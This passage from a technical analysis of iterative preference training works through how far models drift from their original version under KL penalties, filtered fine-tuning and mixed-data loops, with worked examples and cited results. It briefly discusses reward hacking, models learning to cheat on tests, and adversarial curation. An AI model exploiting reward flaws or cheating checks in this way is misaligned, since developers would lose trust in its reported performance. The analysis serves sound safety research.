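Some developers want reward to accumulate across rounds. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains models that handle images and text on increasingly difficult comparisons, and argues that a fixed reference can fail in the late stages. If the original model gives the preferred answer almost no probability, making that answer common incurs a very large KL penalty. A moving reference lets the model raise that probability in stages.

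Shu and colleagues argue that, for the same total number of samples, drawing each batch from the latest policy is more likely to turn up a high-reward answer than drawing them all from π0, provided that π0 gives such answers some probability. But their procedure updates the generating model and the reference together, and much of the benefit comes from updating the generating model. In the three-answer example, moving the reference raises C from 36% of answers to 91% and beyond.

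The most favourable theoretical result treats iterative DPO as steady progress toward an ideal policy π*. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, state that each exact round satisfies

KL(π*‖πt+1) ≤ KL(π*‖πt) − KL(πt+1‖πt),

so every round that changes the model brings it closer to π*. (These divergences from π* average over the answers of π*, the opposite of the direction used for drift.) The proof needs π* to have the highest possible expected reward. However, they define π* as the policy proportional to exp(r), which still gives some probability to worse answers, and for that policy the inequality can fail. Take two answers with rewards 1 and 0, so that π* gives the better one 73% of the time. Starting from an even split with β = 1, the first round lands exactly on π*, and the second overshoots to 88%.

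If π* is instead the policy that gives only the best answers, in their original proportions, the inequality holds. In the three-answer example, the divergence of π* from the current model falls from 4.61 nats to 1.03, 0.09 and 0.01 over three rounds, while total drift rises from 0 to 4.53. Training is approaching a policy at the drift ceiling, log(1/p) nats from the original, so proving steady progress toward it doesn't show that drift stays small. Adding up the inequality over all rounds limits the sum of the per-round divergences to log(1/p), but this is not a limit on total drift.

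Progress of this kind also requires each answer to have a fixed score. People's pairwise preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no set of scores reproduces them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated training on pairwise preferences when the latest policy influences both the next reference and the next batch of data. With aggressive updates and mostly self-generated data, circular preferences can make the policy oscillate indefinitely. Strong, consistent preferences can make it collapse onto a few answers. The paper also identifies settings that guarantee convergence.

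Li and colleagues do cover one case in which a moving reference leaves total drift bounded. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the model learns to prefer expert-written answers to those of its own previous version. If π* now stands for the distribution of expert answers, the exact update is

πt+1 ∝ πt^(1−1/β)·π*^(1/β).

The pull toward the expert answers weakens as the model approaches them. For β of at least 1, every model lies on a path between π0 and π*, and divergence from π0 only increases along that path, so total drift never exceeds KL(π*‖π0). This bound depends on a fixed target, and training on a model's own highest-scoring answers doesn't have one. The bound also depends on a strong penalty. With exact updates and β below 0.5, each round would overshoot the target by more than the last. Li and colleagues set β to 0.001 in experiments with their own variant of the method, but training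 there stops long before any exact optimum.

In the paper's more general theorem, where the reward is relearned each round, the recommended β grows with the square root of the planned number of rounds. The sum of 1/β over the run still grows with that square root, so longer runs are allowed more drift. The theorem also assumes that the model class contains the ideal policy, and its guarantee applies to the average of the models from all rounds, whereas developers normally use the last one.

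Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a model that supplies its own reward, the log-probability it gives to each answer. They track a coverage term κt, which is one divided by the probability of the model's favourite answer, averaged over prompts. A large κt means that the model has no clear favourite. They prove that

κT ≤ U + q^T·(κ0 − U),

where U is a fixed level and q is roughly 1/(1 + √(nc)), with n the number of training examples per round and c the lowest probability that any round's model gives to its favourite answer on any prompt. The influence of a poor starting model therefore shrinks geometrically. The proof assumes that the model class contains each round's optimum, that the favourite always leads the runner-up by some margin, and that the KL penalty is weak, with β no larger than about 1/√n. Since c covers the original model as well, κ0 can't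 exceed 1/c. In the resulting error bound, this means that the part due to the starting model is never larger than the part that remains forever.

A falling κt means the model is becoming more certain of its most likely answers, but the theorem doesn't bound its divergence from π0. With exact updates, each round raises the current probabilities to the power 1 + 1/β. At β = 2, the total power applied to the original probabilities is 1.5 after one round, 2.25 after two, and about 58 after ten. If the KL term kept π0 as its reference, that power would settle at 2.

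The assumption about c does imply a limit on drift for exact updates. These updates never change which answer is most likely, so drift on any prompt stays below log(1/c). But Fu and colleagues point out that c can be very small for long texts. If the most likely token has a probability of at most α at each of H steps, the most likely text has a probability of at most α^H. For 500 tokens at 87% each, the limit on drift is again about 69 nats.

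## How strong must the penalty be to match a quantilizer?

If a model is trained to the exact optimum with a frozen reference, a penalty strength of at least R/log(1/q) gives the same protection as a q-quantilizer after any number of rounds. No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the original model, so the quantilizer's bound on expected cost also holds. A weaker penalty is often enough if the developer only wants to keep total drift within the quantilizer's divergence limit of log(1/q) nats.

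### Two formulas

The first formula comes from the exact optimum's ceiling on the density ratio, exp(R/β). This is at most 1/q when

β ≥ R/log(1/q).

The second comes from the two caps on the optimum's drift, R/β and R²/(8β²). It is enough for either one to be at or below log(1/q), so the condition is

β ≥ the smaller of R/log(1/q) and R/√(8·log(1/q)).

For rewards between 0 and 1, the results are as follows.

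| q | Divergence budget (nats) | β that matches the density-ratio limit | β that matches only the KL budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.434 | 0.233 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.217 | 0.165 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.145 | 0.135 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The last two columns become equal at a budget of 8 nats, where q is about 1 in 3,000, and stay equal for smaller q. The required penalty is proportional to the reward range, so rewards between 0 and 10 need ten times the β that rewards between 0 and 1 do. Both R and the KL are measured over whole answers, not single tokens.

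A smaller β can't guarantee the density-ratio limit for every reward with the same range. If one very rare answer earns the top reward and all the others earn the lowest, that answer's density ratio approaches exp(R/β) as the answer gets rarer. The penalties in the KL column, however, are somewhat higher than necessary. For a given average reward after training, drift is greatest when every answer earns either the highest or the lowest reward, so the worst case is a pass-fail reward with the pass rate that produces the most drift. The lowest penalties that always keep drift within the four budgets are therefore 0.206, 0.131, 0.098 and 0.078.

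### What a KL budget permits

Suppose the original model does something harmful once in a million answers. A 0.01-quantilizer does it at most once in 10,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the original model is at most 4.61 nats. A policy constrained only by that same KL limit can do the harmful thing up to 38% of the time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives α·log(α/p₀) as the approximate KL divergence from raising one output's probability from a tiny p₀ to a much larger α. If p₀ is one in a million, a KL limit of 4.61 nats allows an α of 36%. The exact formula, which also counts the probability taken from the other answers, gives 38%. A smaller p₀ helps little, because it appears only inside the logarithm. If the original model gave a harmful output once in a billion answers, the KL limit would still allow it 25% of the time, while the quantilizer's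 limit would fall to one in ten million.

The gap is narrower if the developer limits the average density ratio instead of the average of its logarithm. The average ratio minus one is the χ² divergence. Under a 0.01-quantilizer the average ratio is at most 100, and a policy with the same limit on its average could give the one-in-a-million answer about 1% of the time. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) points out that the KL penalty grows linearly with the log density ratio, while the χ² penalty grows exponentially. In the paper's tests of several penalties across five environments, χ² often prevented reward hacking better than KL did.

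The 38% figure applies to a limit on the KL alone. If a developer fixes β at the table's 0.165 and training reaches the exact optimum, no answer can become more than exp(1/0.165), or about 430, times as likely, which keeps the one-in-a-million answer below 0.05%. But as Kwa and colleagues note, developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL near a target. If the harmful answer has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0, a target of 4.61 nats would lower β to 0.075, and the optimum would give the harmful answer 38% of the time.

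The density-ratio ceiling also holds only at the exact optimum. Suppose the original model passes a test half the time, β is 0.217, and the one-in-a-million harmful answer also passes. A model that always passes, but gives the harmful answer 15% of the time, has drifted 2.24 nats and has a higher penalised score than the original, 0.51 against 0.50. The exact optimum scores 0.85 and gives the harmful answer only two times in a million.

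### Finding the exact penalty from samples

The two formulas use only the reward's range, so they must allow for the worst possible spread of rewards within it. A developer who can sample the original model can measure the actual spread and often use a weaker penalty.

For one prompt, the developer draws n answers from the original model, scores them, and gives each the weight exp(r/β) for some trial value of β. The estimated drift at the optimum is

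(weighted average of r)/β − log(average weight).

Drift falls as β rises, so the developer can raise β when the estimated drift is over budget and lower it when it is under, until the estimate matches the budget.

The same problem arises in the mathematics of risk, where an analyst wants to know the worst average loss over all probability distributions within a given KL divergence of a trusted one. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, describe the standard answer, called the entropic value-at-risk. The worst distribution is an exponential tilt of the trusted one, and its strength comes from minimising a function of a single variable. With reward in place of loss and the notation used here, that function is

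β·log E_π0[exp(r/β)] + β·log(1/q).

The function's slope at any β is the budget minus the drift, so the function falls while drift is over budget, rises once drift is under budget, and reaches its minimum at the β where drift equals the budget. The minimum value is the tilted policy's average reward at that β.

If rewards under the original model follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the function becomes μ + σ²/(2β) + β·log(1/q), which is smallest at

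β = σ/√(2·log(1/q)).

The matching β is 0.47σ for q = 0.1 and 0.33σ for q = 0.01. Normal rewards have no maximum or minimum, so the range formulas don't apply and the density ratio has no upper limit. With the β for q = 0.01, an answer that scores five standard deviations above the original average becomes about 39,000 times as likely as it was under the original model.

The estimate needs many samples when q is small. Reweighting n samples can never give a drift estimate above log n, so the developer needs more than 1/q samples just to reach the budget, and far more for an accurate estimate. Shu and colleagues show that, for estimating averages under the tilted policy, n samples from the original model are only as useful as n divided by the average squared density ratio samples from the tilted policy itself. For normal rewards at the matching β, that average is 1/q², so one sample from the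 tilted policy is as useful as 100 from the original model when q = 0.1, and 10,000 when q = 0.01. For small q, the range formula may be the only practical choice.

The exact β also differs between prompts, but a training run normally uses one value throughout. Using the largest of these values keeps every prompt's drift within the budget of log(1/q). Choosing β so that the average drift across prompts equals log(1/q) lets some prompts exceed the budget.

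The same weights also give the exact β for the density-ratio limit. The largest ratio at the optimum is exp(r_max/β) divided by the average weight. Here r_max should be the highest score the reward allows, because the sample may not include the best answer.

### Which policy is best under each limit?

The three-answer example shows how much the choice of limit affects reward. The original model gives A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and their rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. B and C make up exactly the top tenth of its answers by reward, so a 0.1-quantilizer gives only those two, in their original 9:1 ratio.

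| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.55 | 2.30 | 10 |
| Tilted policy, β = 0.434 | 70% | 22% | 8% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 7.8 |
| Tilted policy, β = 0.173 | 16% | 28% | 56% | 0.70 | 2.30 | 56 |

The first tilted policy, whose β guarantees the density-ratio limit of 10, earns about a third of the quantilizer's reward. Setting β to 0.382, which makes C exactly ten times as likely, raises the reward only to 0.22. The quantilizer is the best policy under a density-ratio cap because it raises the ratio to the limit for every answer above the cutoff. The tilted policy can do this only for the highest-scoring answer, so B, which has half the reward, stays well below the limit.

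The second tilted policy uses the exact β for the quantilizer's KL budget. It earns more than the quantilizer with the same divergence, but makes C 56 times as likely. No policy with a KL of 2.30 nats or less can earn more. The equality from the proof of the tilted policy,

E[r] = β·log Z + β·KL(π‖π0) − β·KL(π‖π*),

shows why. For any policy within the budget, the second term is no larger than it is for π*, and the third term can only lower the reward.

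A quantilizer's KL never exceeds log(1/q), so the tilted policy that uses this whole budget has at least as high an average reward. The equivalent inequality for losses is that the average loss in the worst fraction q of cases never exceeds the entropic value-at-risk. Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick (2020) use it in *Risk-Sensitive Motion Planning using Entropic Value-at-Risk* to help robots avoid moving obstacles. For normally distributed rewards and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's average reward is 2.67 standard deviations above the original model's, compared with 3.03 for the tilted policy.

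That extra reward comes from making the highest-scoring answers more than 1/q times as likely. This is worthwhile if the reward is accurate at the top of its scale. If the highest scores often come from flaws in the reward, the quantilizer's 1/q limit is more valuable than the extra score.

### Pass-fail rewards

With a pass-fail reward, the two kinds of policy coincide. Let p be the original model's pass rate on a prompt, and let passing be worth 1 and failing 0. The tilted policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor and shrinks every failing answer by another. A quantilizer that splits ties in proportion to the original probabilities does exactly the same, with

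q = p + (1 − p)·exp(−1/β).

At a pass rate p of 1%, a β of 1 gives a quantilizer with q = 0.37, a β of 0.25 gives q = 0.028, and a β of 0.1 gives q = 0.01005. Lowering β further barely changes q, because q can't fall below p. Drift therefore never exceeds log(1/p).

If the pass rate is already at least as high as the developer's intended q, any positive β is enough for either match. At β = 0, a policy that always gives the same passing answer scores as well as one that keeps all the passing answers in their original proportions, and that single answer might have been extremely rare in the original model. Even a tiny penalty makes the policy that keeps the original proportions the unique optimum, although training may take a long time to reach it when the scores differ so little.

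For a pass rate below q, the exact requirement is

β ≥ 1/log((1 − p)/(q − p)).

Knowing the pass rate substantially lowers the required β only when the pass rate is close to q. For q = 0.01, the required β falls from 0.217 to 0.212 if the pass rate is 0.1%, and to 0.189 if it is 0.5%.

These limits also restrict how much the model can improve. Raising a pass rate from 0.1% to 90% requires making passing answers 900 times as likely on average, which exceeds the 100-fold limit of a 0.01-quantilizer. Developers who want large gains on problems the original model almost never solves have to accept a small q on those problems, whichever method they use.

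### Best-of-n as another yardstick

In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n answers from the original model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The chance that a given answer appears among the n draws is at most n times its original probability, so best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely. This gives it the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

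Its divergence is lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about one nat below the quantilizer's budget when n is large. Best-of-100 diverges by at most 3.62 nats, compared with 4.61 for a 0.01-quantilizer. Earlier papers had treated this expression as the exact divergence, which Beirami and colleagues disprove with a model that has two equally likely answers. Its true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n rises. The expression is nearly exact when each possible answer has a probability far below 1/n², as is common for long texts.

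In the three-answer example, best-of-10 gives an average reward of 0.37 with a KL divergence of 0.90 nats from the original model, and makes C 9.6 times as likely. Like the 0.1-quantilizer and the first tilted policy, it keeps the density ratio within 10, and its average reward falls between theirs.

A softer version combines the limits of best-of-n and the KL penalty. The developer draws N answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that its KL is at most log(1/q), where

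q = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)·exp(−R/β).

This is the pass-fail formula with 1/N in place of the pass rate. The limit is log N when β is very small, as for ordinary best-of-N, and R/β when N is very large, as for the tilted policy. The density ratio also stays below 1/q. With N = 100, R = 1 and β = 0.217, no answer becomes more than 50 times as likely, although either limit alone would allow 100. In experiments with a small language model and a weak reward model, Aminian and colleagues found that drawing more answers eventually made ordinary best-of-N worse, and that the softer choice reduced this decline.

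### From a given penalty to a quantilizer

A developer who has already chosen β can rearrange the first formula to find the quantilizer with the same guarantee, q = exp(−R/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, a β of 0.1 guarantees at most 10 nats of drift and corresponds to a q of 1 in 22,000. With β = 0.01, the guarantee weakens to 100 nats, and q is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Li and colleagues used β = 0.001 in their self-play experiments, which would guarantee at most 1,000 nats for the same reward range.

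A cap of 100 nats hardly restricts the model. In the earlier example, a model that gave the same 500-token text every time had drifted only 69 nats. Drift can be much smaller than the cap, but only when something other than the penalty strength, such as a high pass rate, limits it.

A reference that moves every round weakens the penalty to β/T over T rounds, so the density-ratio match requires

β ≥ T·R/log(1/q)

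in every round. To match a 0.1-quantilizer with rewards between 0 and 1, this is 4.34 for ten rounds and 43.4 for a hundred, whereas 0.434 is enough for any number of rounds with a frozen reference. Matching only the KL budget requires T times the corresponding β from the table, or 2.33 and 23.3.

The density-ratio formula for a moving reference still holds if the reward changes between rounds, as long as its range never exceeds R, because the ceilings from each round multiply regardless of which reward is used.

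## Does the cap hold when rounds are filtered fine-tuning?

The R/β cap does not apply to filtered fine-tuning, because training the model to imitate selected good answers does not maximise a penalised reward. A developer can get a similar cap by adding enough of the original model's answers to every round's training data. If selected answers are a small enough share of the data, no answer ever becomes more than a fixed number of times as likely as it was under π0, and total drift stays below the logarithm of that number.

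### What the model learns from filtered data

Imitation training adjusts a model to make its training answers as likely as possible. Shu and colleagues show that when the answers come from a model g and the developer gives each answer y a weight w(y), the best fit is the policy proportional to g(y)·w(y). Two training loops with the same loss function can therefore have different best fits if they sample from different models or weight the answers differently.

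STaR (2022) and ReST (2023), two early loops of this kind, give every kept answer a weight of 1 and every discarded answer a weight of 0. Both train toward the generating model's distribution restricted to the answers that pass the filter. Let ft be this filtered distribution when πt−1 generates the answers in round t.

In the first round, where the answers come from π0, the filtered distribution is a quantilizer with q equal to the fraction of answers that pass. If the test never changes and imitation is perfect, the second round has no effect, because every answer already passes, and total drift stays at log(1/q). A loop that raises the pass mark or keeps the best tenth of every batch continues to drift, like the repeated quantilizer described earlier, which drifts 23 nats in ten rounds.

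Even one round of filtered fine-tuning produces a different policy from the frozen-reference optimum, which still gives failing answers some probability. Shu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives two answers equally often, only one of which passes. With β = 1, the optimal tilted policy gives the passing answer 73% of the time and has a penalised score of 0.62. The filtered policy always gives the passing answer and scores 0.31, which is below the original model's 0.50. The proof of the R/β cap assumes a model that scores at least as well as the original, so it doesn't cover the filtered policy.

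To aim at the frozen-reference optimum by imitation, the developer can sample from π0 and weight each answer by exp(r/β). If the answers come from πt−1 instead, the weight needs a correction for the sampler:

w(y) = (π0(y)/πt−1(y))·exp(r(y)/β).

Without the correction, the reward tilts accumulate as they do with a moving reference. In the second round of the three-answer example, A, B and C have weights of 1, 10 and 100. The correction multiplies these by 2.8, 0.28 and 0.028, so all three become 2.8. With equal weights, the model imitates its own unfiltered answers and so does not change.

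No correction can restore an answer that the generating model has stopped giving. If the first round uses a hard filter, the failing answers disappear from later batches, leaving none to reweight. Large corrections also make training noisy, because a few answers can dominate a batch.

Capping the weights can reduce the noise, but Shu and colleagues point out that it also changes the target. When the answers come from π0 and the weights average one, each weight is a density ratio, so a cap of 10 imposes the same ceiling as a 0.1-quantilizer. In the three-answer example with β = 0.217, capping C's weight at 10 and rescaling the others gives a policy of 45%, 45% and 10%. Its average reward is 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the best uncapped tilted policy under the same ceiling and 0.55 for the quantilizer.

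### A test on Qwen models

BOLT, a procedure from Shu and colleagues, samples answers once from the starting model and scores them. It then weights each answer by exp(r/β), scaled so the weights average one on each prompt, and fine-tunes on this fixed dataset. Shu and colleagues tested it on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, with one run per setting.

The most relevant comparison is with a method that weights each answer by its raw reward, which is the same as filtering if the reward is pass-fail. Both methods trained an 8-billion-parameter model on answers sampled from the original model. Another baseline was GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm that keeps generating new answers during training.

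| Method | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.7% | 55.8% | – |
| Raw-reward weights | 89.2% | 58.4% | 7.0 and 14.3 |
| GRPO | 90.0% | 61.4% | 45.4 and 55.7 |
| BOLT | 90.7% | 62.0% | 6.8 and 13.8 |

BOLT's lead over raw-reward weights fits the theory, but the two methods differ in how they weight prompts as well as in their use of the exponential. Raw rewards give more total weight to easy prompts, where many answers are correct, while BOLT gives every prompt the same total weight. The runs don't separate the effects of these two differences.

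In an iterated version, the latest model becomes both the sampler and the reference. This raised the best accuracy by another 1.0 to 1.7 points across four series of runs, three on school maths and one on programming. Because the reference moves, and Shu and colleagues report accuracy but not divergence from the original model, we don't know how far the models drifted from the original.

### Why restarting from the original weights is not a penalty

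Some developers reload the original weights at the start of every round and train them on the latest filtered data. This changes where training starts, but it doesn't act as a frozen reference, because π0 appears nowhere in the loss. The loss is lowest when the model matches ft, whatever the starting weights.

If 20% of the programs in the latest batch cheat, a fresh copy of the original model that learns the batch well will also cheat 20% of the time. In one round, it picks up the drift that built up over all the previous rounds. Restarting from the original model can limit drift if training stops before the model fits the data, but how much depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and restarting does not set a fixed bound.

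### Adding a KL penalty to imitation

The developer can put π0 into the loss directly and choose πt to minimise

−E_ft[log π] + β·KL(π‖π0).

The first term is the ordinary imitation loss on the filtered answers. Both terms are now in nats, so β is a plain number and can't be compared with the β of a reward objective. If πt does at least as well on this loss as the original model, then

β·KL(πt‖π0) ≤ E_ft[log πt − log π0] = KL(ft‖π0) − KL(ft‖πt),

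and dropping the last term, which can only lower the right-hand side, gives

KL(πt‖π0) ≤ KL(ft‖π0)/β.

In this bound, the filtered data's divergence from the original model, π0, replaces the reward range. The reward range is fixed in advance, but the data come from the previous model and then pass through a filter that may push them further from π0. If β = 0.5 and the data are 3 nats from π0, the bound allows the new model to be 6 nats from π0, and the next batch may start from there. The bound by itself therefore doesn't give a limit that holds for every round.

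A fixed pass-fail test is an exception because the penalised model keeps the passing answers in their original proportions. The filtered data are therefore the same in every round, and the cap is log(1/p)/β.

For other filters, a strong enough penalty also gives a cap. Suppose the filter always keeps at least a fraction s of the current model's answers to each prompt. Then no answer is more than 1/s times as common in the filtered data as in the current model's output, and

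KL(ft‖π0) ≤ log(1/s) + (KL(πt−1‖π0) + 1/e)/s.

The first term is the most that the filter can add by itself. The second allows for a filter that keeps the answers whose probability had already risen most, which can magnify earlier drift by up to 1/s. (The 1/e, about 0.37, allows for answers that had become rarer, which pull the average log ratio down before filtering but may be missing afterwards.) Dividing by β gives a limit on each round's drift in terms of the last round's. If β is greater than 1/s, these limits settle down, and drift never exceeds

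(log(1/s) + 1/(e·s))/(β − 1/s).

If β = 8 and the filter keeps at least a quarter of the answers, total drift stays at or below 0.71 nats after any number of rounds, even if the filter's criteria change. The model also learns very little. If it initially passes a fixed test 25% of the time, its pass rate rises to 33% and stays there.

### Mixing in the original model's answers

Reversing the direction of the penalty gives a simpler method. The developer now minimises

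−E_ft[log π] + β·KL(π0‖π).

The part of KL(π0‖π) that depends on π is −E_π0[log π], which is the imitation loss on the original model's own answers. The whole objective is therefore ordinary imitation on two sources of data, and its optimum is their mixture:

πt = (ft + β·π0)/(1 + β).

The developer needs only a stock of answers from the original model, not a penalty term in the code. Let λ = 1/β be the ratio of selected answers to original ones, so selected answers make up λ/(1 + λ) of the data.

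Every answer keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of its original probability, because the original data contain it at its original rate. That limits KL(π0‖πt) but not total drift, KL(πt‖π0). With λ = 1, half of the new model's answers could be something the original almost never wrote. Capping drift also requires a limit on how much the selection can favour any one answer.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, supply that limit. They model a user who sees K outputs from the current model and picks one, with higher-reward outputs more likely to win. As with best-of-n sampling, selection makes no output more than K times as likely, even if the user always picks the best one. If λ is below 1/(K − 1) and the loop starts at the original model, they prove that

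KL(πt‖π0) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1)) for every t.

The proof follows the largest density ratio from round to round. Suppose no answer is more than M times as likely under πt as under π0. In the selected data, no answer is more than K·M times as likely as under π0, and in the original data the ratio is 1. The next model's ratio is therefore at most

(1 + λKM)/(1 + λ).

This expression equals M when M = 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)). The original model's ratio is 1, which is below M, so no later model's ratio can exceed M. Total drift is an average of log ratios, so it is at most log M.

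This cap limits the density ratio itself, so it gives the quantilizer's protection against rare harms, with q = 1 − λ(K − 1). It also holds when the reward changes every round, because the proof depends on the selection only through the factor K. For a filter that keeps a fraction s of the answers, 1/s replaces K.

To match a quantilizer, the developer sets λ = (1 − q)/(K − 1). With K = 4 and q = 0.01, λ is 0.33, so selected answers can make up about a quarter of the training data. No answer then becomes more than 100 times as likely in any round, and drift stays below 4.61 nats. The largest permitted shares for other settings are as follows.

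| Outputs per choice (K) | Share for q = 0.1 | Share for q = 0.01 | Share at which the cap disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.4% | 49.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 23.1% | 24.8% | 25% |
| 16 | 5.7% | 6.2% | 6.25% |

Near the threshold, a small change in λ can greatly change the final cheating rate. Suppose the original model cheats once in a million answers, and the user picks a cheating answer whenever one of the four answers cheats. At λ = 0.33, the cheating rate settles at about one in 10,000. At λ = 0.35, which raises the selected share from 24.8% to 25.9%, it settles at 2.4%, though only after a few hundred rounds. At λ = 1, it reaches about 46% in roughly twenty rounds. A developer who isn't sure of K or the exact mixture should stay well below the threshold.

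The cap overstates how far a short run can drift. At λ = 0.33 and K = 4, the largest possible density ratio is 1.7 after one round, 8.2 after ten and 53 after a hundred.

If users choose noisily and the reward range R is small, the developer can include more selected data. In Ferbach and colleagues' model, an output with reward r wins with probability proportional to exp(r). Its advantage is largest when it has the highest reward and the others all have the lowest. Even then, the factor is K/(1 + (K − 1)·exp(−R)) instead of K, which is 1.9 for K = 4 and R = 1. The selected share that matches q = 0.01 rises from 24.8% to 52%.

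Mixing limits improvement. At λ = 0.33, three quarters of the data always come from the original model, so a pass rate that starts at 1% can't rise above 26%. In the three-answer example with best-of-4 selection, the loop settles at 76% A, 17% B and 7% C, with an average reward of 0.16 and a drift of 0.12 nats. The tilted policy with β = 0.217, which has the same guaranteed ceiling of 100 on the density ratio, has an average reward of 0.52. Ferbach and colleagues do prove that the mixed loop improves on the original model, with a higher average of exp(r) in every later round.

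The cap depends on the model learning the mixture exactly. Imitation training averages its loss over the data, so the loss barely rises if the model gives a little probability to answers that the data don't contain. Such answers can have enormous density ratios. Shu and colleagues use a counterexample with a rare action to show that a small imitation error doesn't, in general, guarantee a small KL in the direction used for drift. A developer who relies on mixing still needs to sample the new model and measure its drift.

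### Experiments with and without original data

Without any original data, the loop behaves like training with a moving reference. Ferbach and colleagues show that for very large K, t rounds of selection and imitation lead to the tilted policy with β = 1/t. For any K of at least 2, if π0 gives the highest-reward outputs a nonzero probability p, the loop converges to the original model restricted to those outputs, and total drift approaches log(1/p).

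They tested this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, aeroplanes took over within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the highest probability the classifier gave to any class. This reward isn't designed to favour any class, but the class shares still became steadily more unequal.

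Adding real photographs at λ = 1/2 kept the classes roughly equal in the second task, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. This agrees with the theory but doesn't test the cap. λ = 1/2 meets the cap's condition only if K = 2, and K was probably larger, since the experiment kept one image in twenty. Ferbach and colleagues also didn't track KL, only class shares and reward.

Their simpler experiments, on points in a plane, used pairwise choices and equal amounts of real and selected data. The cap disappears at this ratio, yet the model remained stable for five rounds. The limit on the density ratio grows by only 0.5 per round in this case, so with exact learning the density ratio could not have passed 3.5 by then.

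### When users disagree, make mistakes or cheat

In a later paper, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) allow the people who select the outputs to differ in taste and to choose inconsistently. They prove that, under the same condition, λ < 1/(K − 1), the loop converges to a single limit that doesn't depend on the starting model. It remains open whether the loop converges at higher ratios of selected data when K is finite.

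Zhao and colleagues also bound the effect of errors in the reward. If every reward is wrong by at most η, the probability of any set of outputs changes by at most η·λK/(4q), where q = 1 − λ(K − 1) as before. For K = 4 and an error of 0.01, the bound is 3 percentage points at q = 0.1 but 33 at q = 0.01. No such bound holds without original data. If some outputs score almost as well as the best, a small error can then lead the loop to a limit that shares no outputs with the correct one.

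Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider hostile selection, in which a company pays people to choose badly on a rival's platform. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, users liked aeroplanes most, and the attack reversed 20% of the recorded preferences, chosen for maximum effect. The model ended up producing mainly images from the classes users liked least. Mixing in real photographs moved the class shares back toward those of the real data, but not toward what users wanted.

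Wei and Zhang conclude that real data fail as a defence, which is right for their goal of satisfying users. But the same result is encouraging for limiting drift. Hostile users still choose one of K outputs, so the density-ratio cap applies to them too and keeps the model near the original whether or not they choose well.

Users' tastes may also shift toward whatever the model already produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, show that in such a loop without original data, an output with a large enough initial lead takes over completely, and users come to prefer it. With enough original data in every round, the model and its users settle into the same equilibrium wherever they start. The density-ratio proof covers this case too, since it doesn't depend on where preferences come from.

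Differing user preferences can't replace original data as a limit on drift. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that picks one of two reward functions at random for each selection. If each reward favours a clearly separate group of outputs, the model keeps producing both groups, roughly in proportion to how often the loop uses each reward, but stops producing anything else. If the original model gave each group a probability of one in a million and the two rewards are equally common, the model ends up at least 13 nats from the original.

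## When does the cap fail, or hold without preventing harm?

The R/β cap fails when a training run doesn't apply the penalty that the proof assumes. The reward range can grow between rounds, the code can weaken the KL term or reverse its direction, and some developers leave the term out. Even when the cap holds, a small movement away from the original model can do harm, because the cap limits only how far the model moves, not what it moves toward.

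### When the reward range grows

A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers, and the gap between two scores represents the estimated odds that people prefer one to the other. Retraining on more comparisons can make those odds more extreme, which spreads the scores out. If the range of scores grows from 4 to 12 while β stays at 0.1, the cap rises from 40 to 120 nats.

In PPO runs reported in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's score but increased the trained model's win rate in comparisons. Lowering the maximum reward had a similar effect. This fits the formula, since both changes reduce R/β.

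Normalising the reward doesn't reliably fix its range. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the RL algorithm GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt and divides by the group's standard deviation. As noted earlier, this widens the range of a pass-fail reward when passes are rare. With graded rewards, the range can also grow during training, because a model that settles on similar answers gets similar scores, which lowers the standard deviation. A reward range of 1 becomes 5 when the standard deviation is 0.2, and 50 when it falls to 0.02. At β = 0.05, this raises the cap from 100 nats to 1,000, even though the original reward and the penalty are unchanged.

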